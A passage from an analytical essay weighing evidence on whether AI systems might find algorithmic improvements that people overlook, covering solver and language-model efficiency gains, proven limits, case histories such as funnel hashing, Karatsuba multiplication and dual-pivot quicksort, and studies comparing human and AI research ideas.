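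One study measured hardware gains by running the same old program on a Pentium III and on a modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. It measured software gains by running programs from around 2001 and from 2020 on the modern machine and comparing the fastest old program for each problem with the fastest new one. The new software was about nine times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on integer problems, the latter a gain of 22 per cent a year.

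These averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within a day. In a standard collection of 240 integer problems, the new programs could solve 149 that the old ones could not, typically in under two minutes. The speed-up on the whole collection depends on how these failures are counted, which is largely a matter of choice. If a failure counts as taking the full time allowed, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Penalizing failures heavily raises it above 8,000-fold.

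The fiftyfold speedup, too, came only partly from better ideas. Developers had tuned the new programs on the test problems, and these programs can use eight processor cores and far more memory, which the old ones weren't written to do. Still, the result is a useful check on figures that people collected for being impressive. Grace found reports of integer programming roughly doubling in speed every year, which over two decades would make it about a million times faster rather than 50.

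Some signs suggest that the easy gains are running out. Koch and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which one commercial program, CPLEX, became about 12 times faster on integer problems between 1997 and 2002 but only 4.7 times faster in the following ten years. The studies used different problems, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. Koch and colleagues also report that each new idea helps a smaller subset of problems than the last, although every release still brings significant gains.

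Linear programming offers stronger evidence of leftover improvements. The software became nine times faster after 2001, even though theory advanced little and companies had already been competing for years to sell fast solvers. Much of the gain came from simplifying problems before solving them and from more efficient handling of tables that are mostly zeros. Worthwhile improvements clearly remained in 2001, but specialists took two decades to make them, so many were probably not easy for people.

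### Training language models

The claim about AI depends most on the algorithms that train AI systems, because gains there could speed up AI development. Researchers usually measure progress by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model relating the performance of language models from 2012–2023 to their size, training data and date. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or 22,000 over the period.

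This estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Its author, who helped produce the original estimate, acknowledges that it assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. One critic has calculated that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

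In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They undid one improvement at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

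They then trained the old and new designs at a range of sizes. The old design, an LSTM, processes text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the pieces of a passage directly to each other. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning it saves proportionally more computation in larger training runs.

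When they projected this trend to 2023 computing budgets, the switch to an early version of the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a budget between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these account for 88 per cent of an estimated total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. An earlier version of the paper, which projected to 2025 budgets, put the share at 91 per cent. For small training runs, the total gain from all the innovations might be only about 20-fold, less than hardware typically gains in a decade.

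Much depends on the projection, because Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets in question. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

If they are roughly right, the usual way of measuring progress can make one discovery look like many. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year, changing only the size of the training run. Its efficiency seems to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an earlier Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the resulting mistake of crediting a stream of new algorithms with gains that come from using an old one at a larger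 scale.

### Catching up with the leaders

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It uses scores from an index of ten benchmarks to track the least computation any model had needed to reach each level of ability over time. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The author expected a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

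Each trend line in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* is based on only a few models, and the estimates range from about twofold a year at one level of ability to 30,000-fold at another. In the comments, a critic argued that the result was due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute that later models could easily improve on them. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress, but still thought the method unreliable.

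A rate of 16-fold a year is compatible with the estimate of about threefold because the two measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated progress in basic training, judged by how well a model predicts text. The MIRI figure measures how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, and includes some gains from later stages of training. Those who follow know that the goal is achievable, and can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). According to Epoch AI, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. The 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Such gains spread existing abilities quickly, but they are weak evidence of how many undiscovered improvements could advance the best systems.

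Better training data complicate all these estimates. Epoch AI suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from cleaner, better-chosen or machine-written text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives a rough breakdown of the fall in the cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-2. The model cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later a small open project matched it for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and software better fitted to the hardware for 2.5.

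### What smooth curves can hide

That essay was meant to settle an older dispute. One side holds that people working on a machine-learning method soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. The other expects that a great many further improvements remain, together worth orders of magnitude, but that finding them would take thousands of person-years. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, all the gains from better learning algorithms since 2018 probably total less than tenfold, and concludes that the history favours the first side. Its author had no experience of training language models and called the evidence weak.

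A smooth curve with small gains fits equally well whether large, easy improvements are rare or many remain that people find hard. In the two-searcher model, the human record is the same whether the AI's order of difficulty matches ours or is unrelated to it. Historical data alone therefore cannot rule out that a searcher that reasons differently would find many improvements in a short time.

Averaging also makes progress look smoother than it is. If 1,000 problems each became ten times faster to solve once, at a random moment during 20 years, every problem would show one large jump and no other change, but the average would improve by a steady 12 per cent a year. Similarly, Grace's SAT averages changed modestly from one competition to the next, while some individual problems went from unsolved to easy within a couple of years. Sherry and Thompson also found that improvements within a family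 were large but infrequent.

Hanson suggested another explanation in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers cannot explore most of them until computers become fast enough. Algorithms would then improve at about the pace of hardware, however clever the researchers were. He pointed out that algorithms that use many processors at once should then improve faster than those that use one, since single processors had nearly stopped getting faster. If he is right, an AI would speed up progress mainly by judging ideas with less testing than people need.

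Scale-dependent innovations are especially hard to test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method can look unremarkable in a small experiment, and that some might do worse than existing methods until someone scales them up. An AI searching for better training methods would probably use small training runs to evaluate them automatically. It could find many minor improvements that way and still reject a method as important as the Transformer.

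### Plateaus and proven limits

A family of algorithms may stop improving because it has reached a mathematical limit, because people have neglected it, or because the next step is hard. No person or AI can get past a mathematical limit, and finding neglected gains only requires someone to look, so a different way of reasoning helps most where people have tried hard and failed.

Computer scientists establish a limit by proving a lower bound, which is a minimum number of steps that every algorithm for a problem, known or unknown, must take. For example, an algorithm that finds the run of numbers with the largest sum has to read every number in the list, because any number it skipped might be large enough to change the answer. Reading a list of n numbers takes n steps, and the 1982 method already takes a number of steps proportional to n, so the plateau since then is not a sign of neglect.

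A list of 1,000 different items can start in any of 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 orders. If a method sorts the list by comparing pairs of items, each comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Narrowing them to one therefore takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Bubble sort, a simple method, can take 499,500, but merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, never takes more than 8,977. No other comparison method can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than 5 per cent for a list of this length. The same reasoning shows that 20 checks is already the minimum, in the worst case, for finding a name among a million by comparison.

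A lower bound applies only to the problem and the kind of step it specifies. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how many there are of each and write them out in order without comparing any pair. This method, counting sort, takes a number of steps proportional to n. It can beat the bound because it uses a fact about the items, much as halving uses the fact that a list is alphabetical. A lower bound on comparisons also doesn't limit how fast each comparison runs, so a program that already makes the fewest possible comparisons may still be easy to speed up.

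For many important problems, the best known algorithm takes far more steps than anyone has proved necessary. Multiplying two tables of numbers with N rows and N columns takes about N³ steps by the school method and about N^2.37 by the best method known, but nobody has proved that it needs much more than N². With 10,000 rows, the possible gain over the best known method ranges from nothing to about thirtyfold. The methods that are fastest on paper are useless in practice because their step counts include enormous constant factors, which growth rates leave out. Sherry and Thompson treat this as an exception. They could count the steps in 65 per cent of the algorithm families they studied, and found almost no general tendency for these constant factors to rise.

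The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of steps taken by every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of cities. Most computer scientists doubt that a fundamentally faster method exists, but nobody has proved that none does. In some cases they can show that a faster algorithm for one problem would also give a faster algorithm for another, which researchers have tried to speed up for decades without success. This is good evidence that the first problem is hard, but it doesn't prove a limit.

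Sherry and Thompson don't say how many of their flat families have reached a proven limit. At least some had little room to improve, since 19 per cent started with algorithms whose number of steps grew no faster than n log n. If such a problem requires reading the whole input, a better algorithm could be at most about 20 times faster on a million items, ignoring constant factors.

Neglect is harder to establish. The 113 families contain about 900 algorithms, of which only 276 either came first in their family or reduced how fast the number of steps grows with input size. The other 600 or more did neither, though many of these may have aimed to save memory or to run faster on typical inputs. So much work makes general neglect unlikely, but the average of eight algorithms per family could hide some families that hardly anyone studied.

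A long plateau is weak evidence that a family of algorithms has reached its limit. In Sherry and Thompson's data, a family whose best method took n³ steps had a 1.55 per cent chance each year of improving to n². If that chance applied equally to every such family, 46 per cent of them would go 50 years without improving to n², even though all of them could. Some have probably reached their limit, which would make the chance higher for the rest.

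## Case histories of simple improvements found late

Algorithms sometimes stay the same for decades until somebody makes a simple change that specialists had missed or dismissed. Three well-documented cases involve storing items in a table, multiplying long numbers and sorting a list. Each delay had a different cause, which affects what kind of searcher could have ended it sooner.

### A forty-year-old conjecture about hash tables

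A hash table stores items so that a computer can find one without searching through the rest. To store a customer's record, for example, the program uses a formula to turn the customer's name into a random-looking slot number. To find the record later, it applies the formula again and goes straight to that slot.

But two names can lead to the same slot. One common solution, open addressing, gives each item a list of slots to try in order. The program puts the item in a free slot on its list and later finds it by checking the same list in order. In the simplest version, uniform probing, every item's list is in random order and the item goes into the first free slot. When 99 per cent of the slots are full, a random slot is free one time in 100, so adding an item takes about 100 checks. Finding an item takes fewer than five checks on average, because most items went in when the table was emptier.

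More generally, if one slot in x is free, uniform probing takes about x checks to add the last item and, on average, a number proportional to log x to find an item. A "greedy" scheme always uses the first free slot on an item's list. In 1972 Jeffrey Ullman conjectured that no greedy scheme could improve on the log x average, and Andrew Yao proved this in 1985. Yao also conjectured that no greedy scheme could do much better than x for the last item, and nobody settled that question for forty years.

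Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul (2025) disproved Yao's conjecture in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* with a greedy scheme they call funnel hashing. It divides the table into sections, each about three quarters the size of the one before, and divides each section into small buckets. An item's list begins with the slots in one random bucket of the first section. If that bucket is full, the item moves on to one bucket in the second section, then one in the third, and so on. A small reserve at the end holds any items that don't fit in the sections. The scheme never searches a crowded section for its last free slots, but nearly all the buckets in each section still fill up because so many items try it.

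The size of a bucket and the number of sections are both proportional to log x, so the number of checks grows only with (log x)². If one slot in a million is free, the sizes used in the proof allow up to about 3,600 checks before the reserve is used, compared with about a million for uniform probing. If one slot in a thousand is free, both figures are about 1,000, so the proof guarantees no improvement. If a programmer leaves a tenth of the table empty, uniform probing needs only about ten checks, so the discovery matters much more to theory than to most working software.

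A second scheme, elastic hashing, gets below Yao's proven limit on the average number of checks per search by not being greedy. Each item's list mixes slots from different sections, so the first few slots in section two come long before, say, the fiftieth in section one. When the program adds an item, it may try many slots in a nearly full section before putting the item in one of those early slots in the next section. Adding the item takes many checks, but finding it later takes only a few because its slot is early in the list. The average search then takes a constant number of checks, however full the table is. Yao's proof was correct, but it covered only greedy schemes, which always use the first free slot in the list. *A Simple Analysis of Quadratic Probing and Other Open Addressing Schemes* (2026) says the new work shows how fragile his limit was to such assumptions.

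Andrew Krapivin began this work as an undergraduate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Undergraduate Upends a 40-Year-Old Data Science Conjecture* (2025), he had been reading a paper about "tiny pointers", which are compact references to places in a computer's memory, and wanted to make them even smaller. He needed a better way to arrange the data, so he came up with a new hash table, without knowing about Yao's conjecture. His former professor, Martín Farach-Colton, doubted that anyone could improve such a thoroughly studied structure. Farach-Colton asked William Kuszmaul to check the design, and Kuszmaul recognised that it disproved the conjecture.

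After releasing the first version of their paper, Farach-Colton and colleagues learned that other researchers had already used the same basic structure for different purposes. One of these older designs, filter hashing, would have disproved the conjecture with a change to its final layer, but apparently nobody had connected the two. A searcher who knew both could have made the connection without reasoning in an unusual way, although the usual lesson drawn from the case is that Krapivin succeeded because nobody had told him the improvement was impossible.

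*Incremental Open Addressing Has No Time-Space Tradeoff* (Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul, 2026) describes a further improvement, a hash table in which adding an item, finding one, or confirming that one is absent takes constant time on average, even when every slot is full. The table can move items after storing them, but it can't delete them or grow. Kuszmaul and two other colleagues had already proved that constant time is impossible for tables of this kind that allow deletions, so part of this research has reached its limit.

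### Multiplication in three steps instead of four

The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² single-digit multiplications. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured, in 1956 according to lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2019), that no method could do fundamentally better. He reasoned that the usual method was thousands of years old, so somebody would already have found a better one, according to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*. He presented the conjecture at a Moscow seminar in the autumn of 1960. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student who attended, had disproved it.

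To multiply 23 by 41, the school method uses four products: 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Karatsuba's method uses three:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 2 × 4 = 8.
2. Multiply the units digits: 3 × 1 = 3.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25.

The third product equals the sum of the four products from the school method. Subtracting the first two products from it leaves 25 − 8 − 3 = 14, which is the number of tens. The answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943.

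For two-digit numbers this isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but requires three more additions or subtractions. With longer numbers, we can split each into left and right halves, treat the halves as digits, and use the trick again on each of the three smaller products. Every doubling of the length then multiplies the work by about three instead of four. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers this way takes about 59,000 small multiplications instead of about a million.

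In the two-searcher model, the chance that people have missed an improvement depends on how much effort they have put into searching, not on how many years have passed. Before computers, hardly anyone needed to multiply thousand-digit numbers, so hardly anyone had reason to look for a method that helps mainly with long ones. Thousands of years of multiplying may have included very little searching. This weakens Kolmogorov's natural argument that if people have searched for a long time and found nothing, there is probably little left to find.

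The conjecture may even have helped, because it gave a room of able students a specific claim to disprove. Karatsuba's discovery also led to a faster generalisation in 1963 and, in 1971, a method that is faster still for sufficiently long numbers, according to Wikipedia's *Karatsuba algorithm*.

### A sorting method that researchers had rejected

Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item as a pivot, moving smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, then doing the same to each part. After some improvements in the 1990s, almost all programming libraries used nearly identical versions. In 2009 Vladimir Yaroslavskiy, a Russian developer unknown to researchers in the field, released a version he had developed in his free time. It uses two pivots to split the list into three parts. It ran about 10 per cent faster than the version in Java, a widely used programming language, which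 adopted it in 2011.

Wild (2015), in *Why Is Dual-Pivot Quicksort Fast?*, tried to explain why researchers took nearly fifty years to find that quicksort could run faster with two pivots. They had examined the idea in doctoral theses from 1975 and 1991 but found it unpromising. They were right by the usual measure, the number of comparisons between items, since Yaroslavskiy's version makes about 9 per cent more of them than the old Java version.

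But over 25 years, processor speed had grown by about 46 per cent a year, while the rate at which memory could deliver data had grown by 37 per cent, so the ratio between the two had risen roughly fivefold. Processors increasingly had to wait for data, so a method that read less of it could be faster even if it made more comparisons. One round with two pivots reads a third more items than one round of the classic method, but it leaves three smaller parts instead of two, so sorting the list takes fewer rounds. By Wild's count, the old version reads about 12 per cent more items overall, which is close to the difference in measured speed. He calls this explanation plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

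Using two pivots in quicksort probably became an improvement only some time after the 1960s, perhaps not long before 2009, and finding it took somebody willing to retry a rejected idea. New hardware can create easy improvements in this way, even in a field where most had already been found. An AI with an automatic evaluator could do the simple job of rerunning thousands of abandoned methods on each new generation of chips, which would take patience and computing time but no new way of thinking.

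### Why people miss things

There is little evidence for the most popular explanation of cases like Krapivin's, which is that trusted conjectures discourage people from looking for improvements. Kolmogorov's conjecture seems to have attracted the person who disproved it. Yao's conjecture remained a well-known open question, and nobody has counted how many researchers avoided it or how many tried and failed. If trusted conjectures do discourage people, an AI trained on papers that state them could have the same problem. A company could at least run one copy that tries to prove a conjecture and another that tries to disprove it, while a researcher with one career may be reluctant to try both.

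Researchers may also neglect small practical gains because new ideas bring more credit than tuning old ones. Yaroslavskiy did his work in his free time, which fits this explanation, but a single case is weak support, and Wild attributes the delay to outdated models of running time. Developers do tune software when customers pay for speed, as they did with commercial linear programming software.

Filter hashing and Yao's conjecture are a better-supported example of related ideas that went unconnected. Both belonged to the study of hash tables, so this can happen even within a speciality. The problem may get worse as knowledge accumulates. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argued that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can contribute. (He is not the Jones who wrote *Recipes and Economic Growth*.) Inventors can study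 for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists then need to work in teams.

He tested this on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors through a public website. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone also became less likely to change fields between consecutive patents, by about 6 per cent a decade.

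In fields where patents rested on longer chains of earlier patents, inventors worked in larger teams and changed fields less often, but they were hardly any older when they started. The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories. People in fields with more to learn seem to learn a narrower part of it. If so, fewer people know enough about two areas to notice that a method from one solves a problem in the other.

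The birth dates did not come from a random sample of inventors, and the patents covered everything from drugs to furniture, so the figures may not apply closely to algorithms. The three cases also fit Jones's theory poorly in one respect, because the discoveries were made by an undergraduate, a 23-year-old student and a hobbyist. None of them seems to have needed decades of preparation, probably because the improvements were simple. The theory may apply better to discoveries that need a great deal of knowledge, which rarely become famous as things anyone could have found.

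All of these explanations support the premise that people miss improvements. They give much weaker support to the premise that an AI would find different things easy, because ordinary human reasoning eventually produced all three improvements. A faster searcher could have retested two pivots sooner, and one that searched more broadly could have connected filter hashing with Yao's question.

### Outsiders in open contests

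Stories about outsiders are easy to collect, so a study that also counted the outsiders who failed is useful. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solving scientific problems. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. Prizes averaged about $30,000, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

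The site had up to 80,000 registered members, of whom 993 submitted at least one solution. The companies declared 49 problems solved and paid 59 people. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. In one question, respondents rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it).

People further from the problem's field were more likely to win. After correcting for people choosing which problems to enter, each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, which would make the odds for somebody at 7 about a fifth better than for somebody at 1. The evidence for this modest advantage is not strong. The estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the underlying relationship weakened when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, which they attributed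 to the smaller sample.

Among entrants, women were also 23.4 per cent more likely than men to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women's exclusion from the scientific establishment gave them a different perspective, but only seven of the surveyed winners were women.

Nearly three quarters of the winners said they had based their entries wholly or partly on solutions that they or others had already developed, and losers reported much the same. Winners spent about 112 hours on their entries on average, and the others spent 33. There was also weak evidence that people who listed fewer scientific interests did better. The typical winner seems to have been a hard-working specialist who applied a known method to a problem outside their own field. An AI that knew the methods of many fields could do this too, and would have more methods to draw on than a specialist.

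The advantage of distance may also depend on which problems the companies posted. They did not post problems that their own experts found easy, so the contests covered mainly what was left after insiders had searched. Under the two-searcher model, a searcher with different strengths should do well on such problems. The contests do not show that outsiders would have done better on the companies' ordinary work. The companies may also have favoured unfamiliar answers because they had already tried the familiar ones. These were scientific problems for industrial laboratories, and an algorithm that specialists have studied for forty years may be harder to improve.

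### The searches nobody remembers

We cannot estimate how common such discoveries are from a few famous cases, because journalists write about the undergraduate who disproves a conjecture but not about the students who spend a month on a classic problem and get nowhere. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to improve a well-known algorithm, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. After a decade we would have about ten stories of overlooked improvements, even though almost every attempt had failed.

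The InnoCentive figures include many of the failures. On average, 241 people examined the details of each problem and about ten submitted a solution, but 117 of the 166 problems remained unsolved. Even when outsiders have an advantage, it can take many of them to produce one success.

A simple answer may also have been hard to find. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer, and the difference grows with the size of the number. Funnel hashing can be explained in a paragraph, but its inventors had to find it among a vast number of other ways to arrange a hash table.

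How long the discoverer took and how many others had tried are better guides to how easy a result was to find. By that standard, the strongest case is Karatsuba's method, which he found within a week of the seminar. The case for the hash-table result is weaker. The computer scientist Sepehr Assadi told Quanta Magazine that it could have taken another forty years to find the right answer. To judge two-pivot quicksort, we would need to know how many other variations programmers had tried without success.

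Forgotten failures make easy improvements look more common than they are, but case histories also have the opposite bias because they include only improvements that somebody eventually found. They leave out any that people are very unlikely to find, however simple those would look to a different kind of searcher.

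## Studies comparing human and AI research ideas

To learn whether AI finds easy what people find hard, researchers have to compare what people and AI systems come up with on the same problems. They can't learn this from case histories. The results of these comparisons depend heavily on how the AI system learned.

### Learning from results and learning from people

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by starting with only the rules, playing against itself, and adjusting its play according to who won. It never saw a human game, so its training did not penalize strong moves for looking wrong to people.

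A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, so it is unlikely to suggest an idea that people rarely write about in similar contexts. Suppose a useful idea has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming up each time somebody asks a model for suggestions. After 4,000 requests, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that it has come up even once. A model can therefore miss the same ideas that people have missed, even simple ones that it might rate as useful if a person proposed them.

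Later training with an automatic evaluator can correct some of them, but the evaluator can't reward an idea the model never tries, so the least likely ideas may stay unlikely. One remedy is to try far more candidates. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) claims that an AI can search a larger range of training algorithms than researchers could explore by hand, although this is more an advantage of speed than a different way of reasoning.

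Even a system that learns through self-play isn't completely unlike us. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network. Playing chess well seems to require some of the same ideas from any player. The same is probably true of computing, since any capable searcher would eventually notice that you can search an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it.

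### Chess ideas that world champions had missed

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. From a given position, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations and prefers one. Its network's activity at each position is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for ways of weighting these numbers that gave a higher total at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones. They favoured weightings that used few of the numbers, and treated each weighting they found as a candidate concept, a piece of knowledge that could motivate a plan.

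To check whether a candidate was useful, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating that candidate. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's own games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This left fewer than two in every 100 of the original candidates.

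Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles that illustrated 13 of these concepts. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts, tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's answers | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
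| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the opposing king just enough for White to later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that players normally consider bad and that loses here if the pawn has not advanced.

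The experiment had no comparison group that studied other positions, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept. The experiment also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. But people have studied chess for centuries, and in recent decades with the help of very strong programs, and AlphaZero's plans still surprised the best players in the world. The players could apply some of these plans after seeing a few examples. The claim about easy gains requires ideas that are hard for people to find but not especially hard to use, and these plans were apparently ideas of that kind.

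It is less clear how many such ideas there are. Schut and colleagues used a rough proxy for the number of concepts, counting the independent patterns of activity that a sample of positions produced in one late layer of the network. Positions from AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and those from grandmasters' games 7,857, a difference of only 5 per cent. Even a small difference could lead to a burst of discoveries in a field that people have nearly exhausted. The experiment also does not settle whether AlphaZero's advantage was speed, since a program can play far more games than any person. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero also lacks some human habits, such as giving great weight to the value of the pieces.

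### Hypotheses between separate communities

People can also miss an idea because the facts it depends on are known to different groups. One group of medical researchers had linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood. Another group knew that fish oil makes blood thinner. The information scientist Don Swanson combined these findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported him.

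Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, wrote a program that does this kind of search. They built a network that links each paper's authors to the materials and properties the paper mentions. The program starts at a property, such as the ability to turn heat into electricity, and picks a random paper that mentions it. It then picks a random author or material from that paper, moves to another paper with the same author or material, and repeats. If these random walks often arrive at a material, somebody is likely to connect it with the property soon, through reading or conversation.

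This method used only papers from before 2001 and predicted later discoveries of energy materials about twice as accurately as a method that used the papers' text and ignored their authors. For Covid-19, researchers began clinical trials within a year on 38 per cent of the treatments it picked, compared with 10 per cent for the text method. A trial shows that researchers took a treatment seriously, not that it worked, so the figures mainly confirm that the method can predict what researchers will investigate.

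Sourati and Evans then searched for hypotheses far from existing researchers, which they call "alien" hypotheses. Their program gave each hypothesis one score for scientific plausibility, estimated from the literature, and another for the distance between the material and the property in the network of authors. A setting from −1 to 1 controlled the balance between the two scores. Negative values favoured hypotheses close to existing researchers, positive values favoured distant ones, and zero ignored distance. As the setting rose, scientists later published fewer of the program's suggestions, and for most properties they took longer to reach the ones they did publish.

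If scientists had neglected these hypotheses because they were poor, quality should have fallen as quickly as the share that people would publish. Sourati and Evans tested this with independent scores from physical theory or databases of protein interactions, which were available for about 45 per cent of the properties. Average scores held up until the setting reached about 0.4, well after the publishable share had dropped. At lower settings, they rose above the average for published discoveries. The most promising range was between 0.2 and 0.3.

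Nobody tested the undiscovered hypotheses in a laboratory, though, and a drug that scores well in theory may still be toxic. The study covers materials and medicine, where a hypothesis can take the simple form "this substance has that property". It also traces the blind spot to which researchers work near each other. A person who knew both fields might have had the same idea, much as somebody who knew both filter hashing and Yao's conjecture could have connected them. The results therefore support the premise that people miss good ideas, and suggest that broad knowledge would be enough to find some of them. A similar program could look for algorithms whose users share few co-authors. Testing combinations of those algorithms with an automatic evaluator would often cost far less than testing a drug.

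### Ideas that seemed better before anyone tried them

For computer science, the most direct comparisons involve language models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to each write one idea about prompting, which means wording a model's instructions to get better results. A system using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved related papers and then wrote ideas on the same topics. Si and colleagues put all the ideas into a uniform style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them.

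The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, and the difference was significant in three statistical tests. Reviewers gave the AI ideas slightly lower scores for feasibility and slightly higher ones for expected effectiveness, but these differences could easily have been due to chance.

The human ideas were not the experts' best. The experts had ten days and spent about five and a half hours on average, and 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. They typically ranked it only in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

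In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out the ideas, which were randomly assigned, and reviewers scored the results. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores.

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
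|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score fell from 4.83 to 4.78. This shows that the AI's apparent lead came largely from reviewers overestimating how well its ideas would turn out. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that they were better.

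A high novelty score is therefore poor evidence that an AI has strengths people lack. A new idea may be one that nobody has pursued because it doesn't work, and an improvement must also beat the baseline. However, the AI in this experiment had to choose its best ideas before anyone tested them, a disadvantage it would not have in much of computer science, and its method of choosing was weak. When Si and colleagues asked language models to separate the best-reviewed ideas from the worst, even the most accurate model was right only 53 per cent of the time. A system that could run its own experiments cheaply could test its ideas instead of predicting which would work. The model also dates from 2024, and its successors may have better judgement.

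### The same suggestions again and again

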